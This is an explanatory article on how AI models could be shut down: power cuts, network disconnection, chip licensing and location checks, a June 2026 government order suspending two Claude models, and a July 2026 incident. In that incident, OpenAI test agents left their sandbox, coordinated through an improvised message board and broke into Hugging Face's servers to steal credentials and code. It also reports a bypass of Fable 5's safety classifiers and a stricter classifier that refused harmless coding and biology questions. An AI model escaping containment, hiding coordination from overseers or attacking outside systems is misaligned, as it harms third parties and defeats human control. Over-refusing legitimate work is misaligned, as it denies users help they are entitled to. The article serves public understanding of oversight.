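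News reports can encourage people to picture a rogue AI as a single creature. Raw Story referred to a "rogue ChatGPT model that escaped the lab" and masterminded a cyberattack. Axios described the OpenAI incident of that summer as several agents evading their controls and working together. Stopping several agents requires finding out which programs are running, on whose machines and with what credentials, rather than catching one escaped creature.

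### What a power cut would do

Some data centers have an emergency power-off button, something like the red button people imagine. It usually sits near an exit and cuts electricity to a computer room so that firefighters can enter safely. Pressing it would stop every copy of a model running in that room.

Cutting the power to one building wouldn't stop the copies of an AI model running in other buildings, which may be in several countries and belong to several companies. Software called a load balancer sends each request to a machine with room for it. If one building stops responding, the load balancer sends its requests to the others.

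Suppose a model runs in eight data centers of equal size, each using 70% of its capacity. If one loses power, the other seven can take over its work by running at 80%. If a second fails, the remaining six will run at about 93%, and users may notice slower answers. After a third failure, the remaining five can't handle all the requests, so the company has to turn some users away, but the model still answers the rest. To stop the model completely by cutting power, someone would have to shut down all eight before the company could move the work to a ninth.

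Cutting off a site's grid supply may not stop the computers either. Data centers commonly have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that can run for a day or more, and some have their own power stations. In the Bartiromo interview, Trump took credit for letting AI companies build their own plants because the grid couldn't supply enough electricity. "They're becoming a utility," he said in the transcript published by Senate Democrats. A few minutes later he agreed there should be a kill switch. But the more electricity the companies generate themselves, the less an outside utility can do to stop them, so anyone who wanted to cut the power would need the companies' cooperation or physical access to the sites.

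A power cut leaves the model weights on the disks, so the same model can start again when electricity returns. To keep it off, someone has to guard the site, remove the disks or make the operator promise not to restart it.

Still, pulling the plug can work as people picture it, but only if every copy of the model is in a known building and the people in charge of all those buildings agree to stop it. However intelligent the model is, it can't run without electricity, and staff can open circuit breakers by hand even if the software no longer responds to their commands.

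### Disconnecting the network instead

Engineers could also disconnect the computers from the internet but leave them running. Users would immediately lose access to the model. An agent inside the data center could continue any work that needed only local files, but it couldn't send emails, make payments or attack outside systems. Investigators would keep the logs and the contents of memory, which a power cut might destroy. If an agent is harming outsiders, disconnecting it is usually a better first step than cutting the power.

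On October 4, 2021, Facebook accidentally disconnected its data centers from one another and from the internet with a faulty command during routine maintenance. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours, although the servers still had power. The fault also disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to fix it, and security measures at the buildings slowed the staff who went to repair the equipment in person.

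The accident offers some support for both popular beliefs. One command took some of the world's largest services offline, so a company's network can have something close to a plug. But operators lost access to their own systems for hours, even though no AI was trying to keep them out. An off switch that depends on the same network as the system it controls may fail in an emergency, so a company that wants a reliable one needs a separate way to reach its equipment.

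Disconnecting a model's data center is less effective at stopping a customer's agent, because the agent's program usually runs elsewhere and could switch to another provider's model.

### Who could order a shutdown, and what else would stop

The company that runs a model can shut it down most easily, because it knows where all the machines are and can turn off its own and end its work on rented ones. A cloud company can stop its servers but may not know which ones are running a particular customer's model for a particular purpose. A utility can disconnect a building but knows even less about what happens inside.

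Governments have some powers over electricity and communications, but designed them for other emergencies. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more, including large data centers, to have equipment that lets the grid cut their consumption in a severe shortage. The law is meant to keep homes supplied with power, and a data center can respond by starting its generators, so its computers may keep running. At the federal level, the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close communications facilities during a war or a threat of war. Lawyers have argued for years about whether this covers the internet, and nobody has tested it against an AI company.

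A government would therefore probably order the company to stop the model and use physical measures, such as cutting the power, only if it refused. If the company is in another country, the government may have no physical measures short of sabotage or military force.

A government that cut power to a shared data center to stop one AI model could also disrupt unrelated services. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and the AI search service Perplexity. Officials would hesitate to cause similar disruption on uncertain evidence, and that delay could matter more than the minutes it takes to cut the power.

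Buildings that contain only one company's AI chips would be easier to shut down without harming others. People who use that company's AI would still lose the service, but a bank next door would keep working.

### A chip that needs a license

Some researchers want to put the switch in the chip. The advantage is that it would work wherever the chip was, including in a building that the authorities couldn't find or enter. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed "secure, governable" AI chips that would need valid authorization to run. Axios calls this the ultimate kill switch among the current proposals. The authorization would take the form of an operating license, which could work like this:

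1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and a protected component that can block or slow down the chip's main processors.
2. The buyer registers the chip with a licensing body, which could be the manufacturer or a government agency.
3. The licensing body issues a short digital message that names the chip and gives an expiry date. It adds a digital signature, a code that only the licensing body can produce but that any of the chips can check.
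4. The protected component checks the signature and lets the chip run until the license expires.
5. The owner applies for a new license before then. If the licensing body refuses, the chip stops or slows down on the expiry date.

The licensing body can stop the chip by not renewing its license, so it doesn't have to send a command. A smuggler could block a command by keeping the chip offline, but would then also miss the renewal. The smuggler couldn't forge a renewal without the licensing body's signing key.

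The length of the license is a compromise between stopping chips quickly and keeping them running if the licensing body fails. If licenses last 30 days and expire evenly over the month, half of the chips will still be running 15 days after the licensing body stops renewing them. That's fast enough to make stolen chips a poor investment, but too slow to stop an agent that is already attacking a hospital. One-day licenses would stop chips faster, but a day-long failure at the licensing body would shut down every chip in the scheme, including those in hospitals. A regulator could add an immediate stop command for chips that are online and use expiry for the others.

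Researchers at RAND described two related mechanisms in 2024, mainly as a way to enforce export rules. One is offline licensing, in which a chip needs new authorization after a certain amount of use but doesn't have to stay connected to the internet. The other lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. A buyer could use a small group of chips for ordinary work but couldn't combine thousands from different sources into a supercomputer for training a powerful model. This limit on connections would do little to stop a finished model that can run on a small group of chips.

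None of these mechanisms identifies the model a chip is running. The license applies to the chip, which may run a dangerous agent at one time and a weather forecast at another. To stop a particular model, the licensing body would have to know which chips were running it and disable everything else on them too. Meanwhile, the operator could move the model to other licensed chips. A chip license would be most useful against an operator who has lost all right to use advanced chips, such as a smuggling ring, or in an emergency serious enough that officials were willing to stop whole clusters.

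### The case for doing it in hardware

Aguirre argues for a hardware switch on the grounds that people can't rely on software alone to control an AI that is better than they are at finding software flaws. He points to Anthropic's Mythos model, which before its release found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. He thinks nobody should build highly superhuman AI, but that hardware-level control would be necessary if someone did.

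The premise about software is strong, and the Mythos results strengthen it. But a chip's protected component also runs software, and its design may contain errors. The component is smaller than an operating system, so engineers can examine it more thoroughly. That's a reason to expect fewer flaws, although a very capable attacker would need only one.

Aguirre also argues that the technology is close at hand. He compares it to the features that let people shut down an iPhone remotely, and the Future of Life Institute reports that it has built a prototype for AI chips. He concludes that Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could surely do the same at scale. A prototype shows that a mechanism can work when everyone cooperates, but it is harder to make one that still works after an owner with a laboratory has spent months taking the chip apart. According to Axios, the Center for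 a New American Security accepted that existing versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. It also suggested that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism. Otherwise, buyers who disliked licenses could look for chips without the mechanism.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification, a more modest control than a license, would tell the seller or a regulator roughly where a chip was, so they could notice if a chip sold to a firm in Malaysia had turned up in China. The usual proposal is to measure how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back. Satellite navigation isn't much use for this, because data centers block the signals and an owner could fake them.

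A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it at once. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the real distance is probably less than 400 kilometers. With several servers in different places, the verifier can narrow down the area.

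The method gives only a maximum distance. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer unless someone extracts the secret key and puts it in a device near the server. A slow network can also make a chip seem too far away when it is where it should be. The method is still often good enough for catching smugglers, since the verifier only needs to know whether the chip is near its expected location.

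Knowing where a chip is doesn't stop it from running. A regulator who finds a smuggled chip can refuse to renew its license, if it has one. If it doesn't, the seller can refuse to sell the customer more chips, and the police can investigate if the chip is in their jurisdiction. Location verification also doesn't show what a chip is computing.

### Attackers, old chips and Nvidia

Any mechanism that can stop chips remotely could be misused. An attacker who could send a false stop command to millions of chips might shut down banks and hospitals as well as AI models. Licenses that expire unless renewed are safer in this respect, because there is no stop command to forge. The attacker would have to block the renewals, perhaps by knocking the licensing body's servers offline until the existing licenses ran out. Longer licenses would give the licensing body more time to recover, but would also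 delay a deliberate shutdown.

Someone who stole the signing key could issue valid licenses to smuggled chips, and the switch would no longer work against the people it was meant for. Requiring several organizations to sign each license would make theft harder and prevent any one of them from disabling a rival's chips. A foreign government may still not want its hospitals or army to run on chips that Washington can turn off, even if Washington promises never to do so.

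Chips already in use are another difficulty, because manufacturers have sold millions of AI chips without a licensing mechanism. They might add a weaker version to some by updating the firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, but owners could refuse the update. A rule for new chips would cover more of the chips in use over several years, as old ones wore out or became too slow to compete, but it would do little in an emergency next month.

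Nvidia has opposed hardware switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors and shouldn't have them, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. He also rejected the comparison with phones that Aguirre later made. He argued that a phone's owner chooses to turn on remote locking and controls it, whereas someone else would control a switch in a chip. This difference is real, but it mainly concerns who should have authority over the chip and doesn't show that engineers couldn't make the switch secure.

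Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Customers in China would have been less likely to buy a chip that Americans could disable. Reber's security argument may still be right, but Nvidia's interest in sales makes his opposition weak evidence about whether the idea would work.

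Members of Congress have made more concrete proposals for verifying where chips are than for licensing. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill as introduced didn't require a switch to turn the chips off.

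Nvidia was more willing to help locate chips than to help shut them down. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had developed software that customers could install to monitor their chips, including their location. To locate a chip, the software uses the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers, along with security features already in the chip. Installing the software is optional, so a smuggler can leave it out.

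## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take two of its AI models offline worldwide. Officials did this by sending the company a letter and didn't need access to chips or power supplies. Within hours, Anthropic stopped answering requests for the two models.

The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the project in early June. Fable 5 was the version for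 general use. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that might help with a cyberattack.

### From a warning to a shutdown

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of the cloud companies that run its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government called to say that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no details.

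The models were still running when that deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to give either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

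The shutdown was complete less than five hours after the letter and about a day after Amazon's warning. Most of that day was spent arguing, and blocking the requests was probably the quickest part.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 named US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, from the German Marshall Fund think tank, dates this partial return to June 30, but Anthropic also gives June 26 as the approval date. The letter didn't mention Fable 5. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

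| Period | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to June 12 | Anyone in a country that Anthropic serves | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to June 26 | None | None |
| June 26 to June 30 | None | More than 100 named US institutions |
| From July 1 | Anyone in a country that Anthropic serves, with a stricter classifier | The same US institutions, with other partners to follow |

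Anthropic had trained the stricter classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says it does so in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

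Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for and address security risks, work with officials on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

O'Brien and colleagues proposed a range of deployment corrections that vary in severity. The episode began with the most severe, a shutdown, and ended with a milder one, a restriction on what the model would do. Starting with the restriction would have required a classifier that didn't exist yet on June 12. If a company could build one in hours, officials would have less reason to demand a shutdown.

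### Why closing access was enough

Both models were hosted, so customers, unlike users of an open-weight model, had no copy to run once the servers stopped accepting their requests. The two models were also available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so the shutdown had to cover those too. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout.

Anthropic could bring both models back because it had kept the weights. Someone worried about a truly dangerous model might see this as a weakness, because such a shutdown lasts only as long as the company obeys the order and keeps the weights from being stolen. But the finding about safeguards was disputed, so a reversible measure was a better choice than deletion.

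Someone who thinks a company can simply switch off its chatbot would have predicted these events correctly. The government, however, could not shut the models down itself and had to act through Anthropic. It asked the company to withdraw them on Friday morning and again at 1 p.m., but they stayed up until it made a legal demand backed by penalties, which it could do because Anthropic was within its jurisdiction. A government without that power over the developer would have had to block the service at its own border or ask Washington for help.

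### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order didn't require Anthropic to cut off American citizens in the United States, but the company did so because, it later explained, it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa would count.

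An online service typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and internet address. The internet address gives a rough location, and the card suggests where the customer banks, but neither reveals nationality. Axios reports that Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out of its most advanced models, so it had some ability to screen users. But checking every Fable 5 user's passport in a single evening would have been much harder.

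Business accounts are harder still to check, because one account may serve thousands of employees, or an app whose users Anthropic has never dealt with. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that they might also have to control indirect use, such as when an internal tool or an agent passes a foreign employee's request to the model. Anthropic would therefore have had to depend on its customers' checks as well as its own.

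Even an accurate nationality check would have left the company exposed to possible criminal penalties. If a model had 100 million users, half of them foreign, a check that caught 99% of the foreign users would still let half a million through. A cautious company would therefore shut everyone out until it had a better method or a narrower order.

The June 26 letter was narrower. It listed organizations and exempted their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own, so nobody had to check their nationality. Anthropic already knew which organizations had Mythos 5 because it had chosen them. A similar list couldn't have worked for Fable 5 because anyone could sign up for it.

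How precisely a company can shut down a model therefore depends on what it knows about its users. If it verified their identities, it could cut off one group and keep serving everyone else. But people would then have to show identification to use a chatbot, and governments could more easily exclude groups they disliked. An order based on location would have required less personal information and might have let most Americans keep using the models, although people can disguise their location with software.

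### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on export law, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter to notify it that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

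The June 12 letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a power to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about military intelligence some basis, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require licenses for every foreign person worldwide.

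The rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer who shows a secret chip design to a visiting foreign researcher may have exported it.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for these rules, because they are the technology itself. But a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, because ordinary users never receive the weights. To reach those users, the government had to treat answering a question as an export.

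There are good reasons to doubt that using a model remotely is an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Its supporters evidently thought existing law didn't cover it.

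The government's best answer may be that ordinary use could leak some of the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the rules don't treat a similar risk in software as enough. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can sometimes work back from object code to source code, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export. If the risk of extraction doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation would make access to a model one.

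Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a dangerous answer is itself controlled technology because it contains information needed to build or use a cyberattack tool. A user clearly does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying any kind of answer, and it covered people who only wanted help with an essay.

Some lawyers thought the government had acted sensibly. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case that export law has always covered software and other intangible technology, and that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and settle the technical questions later. This is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but it leaves open whether the law gave the department authority over remote use.

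Anthropic could easily cut everyone off because the models' weights stayed on its servers. This also made the legal basis for the shutdown weak, because it's doubtful that users abroad had ever received an export if the weights stayed with Anthropic.

No court has decided the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes that Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned. Anthropic complied and negotiated. A developer that wants its model back quickly has little reason to spend months in court, so the department could use the same legal theory again without a judge having reviewed it.

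### How serious the bypass was

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's account, which Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, in a way he linked to the operation of a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick, in his letter, warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would not have been issued if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

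Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, called the bypass narrow and said the vulnerabilities Anthropic had seen were minor and already known. The company then tested other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much smaller model.

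Outside experts mostly sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

On the public evidence, Anthropic's description of this finding is more convincing than the government's, although the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic. Anthropic named the models it compared, so rivals and officials could repeat its tests, while the government published no evidence of its own. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

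The officials still had some reason for alarm. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept Mythos-level hacking abilities from the general public. A small gap in those safeguards could have been an early sign of a larger one, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a method that gets past all of a model's safeguards. In a House of Lords debate on June 16, a member claimed that Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards before the launch. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models but didn't address the claim.

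The government may have had another concern. Semafor reported that officials worried about Mythos reaching partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that a related report of a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos came from a single source, and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. If partners were the real worry, the remedy was to review who had Mythos 5, since withdrawing Fable 5 from the public would not have addressed it.

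### What customers lost and what they used instead

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses depended on it. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* gives this as the reason the order had limited immediate impact. The same order against a model that companies had built on for a year would have done far more harm.

Most customers also had a fallback, because Opus 4.8 and competitors' models were still available. The technology advisory firm Gartner told customers to choose a substitute for each task rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic one, since a weaker model might make new mistakes or handle tools differently. People would have to take over work that only the best model could do. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that some firms may have been using Fable 5 without having decided to, because their software switches automatically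 to the newest model.

Legion's software depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it couldn't win back ground lost to competitors. Plaintiffs who want an injunction normally have to show irreparable harm, so Legion had a legal reason to describe the harm this way. It had also operated without Fable 5 until June 9.

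Security teams had fewer alternatives. Glasswing partners were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did, and no other model was as good at it. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while still evaluating the two models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss set back allies' cyber capabilities. If Anthropic was right that attackers could get the same help from other models, the order may have hurt defenders more than it hurt the attackers it was meant to stop.

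Contracts gave customers little protection during the 18-day suspension. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the suspension was too long for clauses that compensate customers for brief outages and perhaps too short for clauses that let them end a contract. The law firm, which represented Legion, recommends that contracts say what happens when a government withdraws a model, including how fast the supplier must move customers to another one.

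### The Pentagon's slower removal

The government had already tried to end its own use of Anthropic's products. In February 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using the models.

But the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, still had analysts using Mythos in June. Some of them lost it only because of the Commerce Department's order, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), and the agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. One agency is weak evidence about the whole Pentagon, especially since Mythos was unusually valuable to it. Still, the contrast between four months and five hours makes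 sense. A customer removing a model has to find every tool and contract that relies on it, arrange replacements and resist requests for exceptions. The provider can end all of those uses by no longer running the model for that customer.

### Reactions in Congress and abroad

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions about the department's decision, in a letter published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could return. They also asked whether the department had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem first.

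Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified at a House hearing in July that the order had followed the government's own assessment of the risks and not a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). No other department had formally reviewed the order, and he said the law didn't require such a review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

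Foreign politicians cared less about the procedure than about their own exposure to such shutdowns. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, objected to relying on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports both remarks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

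Britain asked for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The effects on allies outlasted the order. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which had negotiated access to Mythos 5 in early June, received it only after Anthropic released the next version on September 1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic didn't give that version to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although comparable US organizations had access.

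The US government had the same fear about its own suppliers. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the order directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then compelled Anthropic to cut off allies in this way.

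Americans who want a guaranteed off switch and Europeans who fear a "kill switch" may be talking about the same control. Their views differ because the Americans expect it to protect them and the Europeans expect someone else to use it against them. If allies respond by moving to Chinese models or to models they can run themselves, the next American order will shut off less of the AI they use.

### Stopping a model without a rule for when to stop it

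Hoefer, a government relations strategist, describes two standards the government could have applied. The narrower standard restricts a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. The broader standard restricts any model with a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's finding gave little reason to act under the narrower standard. Under the broader one, officials could withdraw nearly every leading model. The main argument for the broader standard is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. That argument is weaker for a hosted model, because the company can still withdraw the model, although it can't take back what users have already learned.

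The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models before release, so the government has some way to judge them. Hoefer finds that no published rule connects the results to restrictions.

Anthropic has begun drafting part of one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposed scale would rate a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, so the scale favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute, though that criterion is still sensible to measure. The scale would only guide companies' own responses, and the Commerce Department could ignore it.

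Anthropic got no hearing and no written reasons for the order beyond the general warning about foreign military intelligence. Spencer Fane notes that the June 30 letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and offers no right of appeal. Kessler told the House that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing new models before release, a threat that means the process isn't very voluntary.

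Anthropic doesn't dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block models that independent testers find unacceptably risky, with protections against arbitrary or political decisions. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write the standards and the procedure.

A slow procedure would be useless if a model were helping someone attack a power grid that night. Courts handle similar emergencies with temporary restraining orders, which a federal judge can issue without hearing the other side. An order expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it or the other side agrees to an extension. Under a similar rule, Lutnick could still have had both models offline by 10 p.m. on June 12, but he would have had until June 26 to justify keeping them offline.

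## The OpenAI test agents that left their sandbox in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Stopping them should have been easier than taking Claude Fable 5 offline, because they ran on machines that OpenAI controlled, no customer depended on them, and the company didn't need an order from anyone. But OpenAI only began shutting down the tests on July 19, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and nearly eight weeks after one of its teams first saw agents using the internet without permission.

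### What the sandbox was meant to do

AI companies test how well a new model can hack so that they know what safeguards it needs. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a software vulnerability. In its disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. The sandbox was meant to keep the test safe without those classifiers.

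According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud, where agents run code and edit files. The agents in these tests weren't supposed to have internet access or communicate with one another.

A sealed computer would be safest, but agents often need to install standard software to do their tasks. OpenAI therefore let the sandboxes reach a software library on its own network. Every such connection is a possible way out, so a sandbox's security depends on the services it can reach. A firm that puts an invoice agent in a sandbox has the same problem, because the agent needs a connection to the bank to make payments.

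Some of the agents got past these limits, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with its safeguards on.

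According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

### From the first sighting to the shutdown

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
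|---|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The tests and training runs continued |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and OpenAI's responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | An internal service had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline and replaced it |
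| July 7 | OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about | It resumed the hacking tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose it was | It disclosed the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI had learned of the intrusion | As a Hugging Face customer, it asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
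| July 20 | The two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials | OpenAI blocked the test from running at all, and disclosed its role on July 21 |

OpenAI probably had its best chance to prevent the breach on June 27, when responders had already found that agents in an ExploitGym run were leaving messages for one another and moving through the network. The messages were a sign that the agents had left their task, because they were supposed to work alone on targets inside the sandbox. On-call staff let the run continue, possibly because odd network activity is normal in a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the agents' behavior among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

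In early July OpenAI paused some tests. It revoked credentials, fixed the flaws it had found and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' messages. It then restarted the tests without understanding why agents were looking for a way out. The earliest agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet about three hours later, at 00:06 on July 8.

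A large part of the attack ended before OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, because the agents hadn't expected to run out of budget together. If so, the process shut down agents that had spent a day breaking into another company's servers, apparently without anyone having decided to stop an attack.

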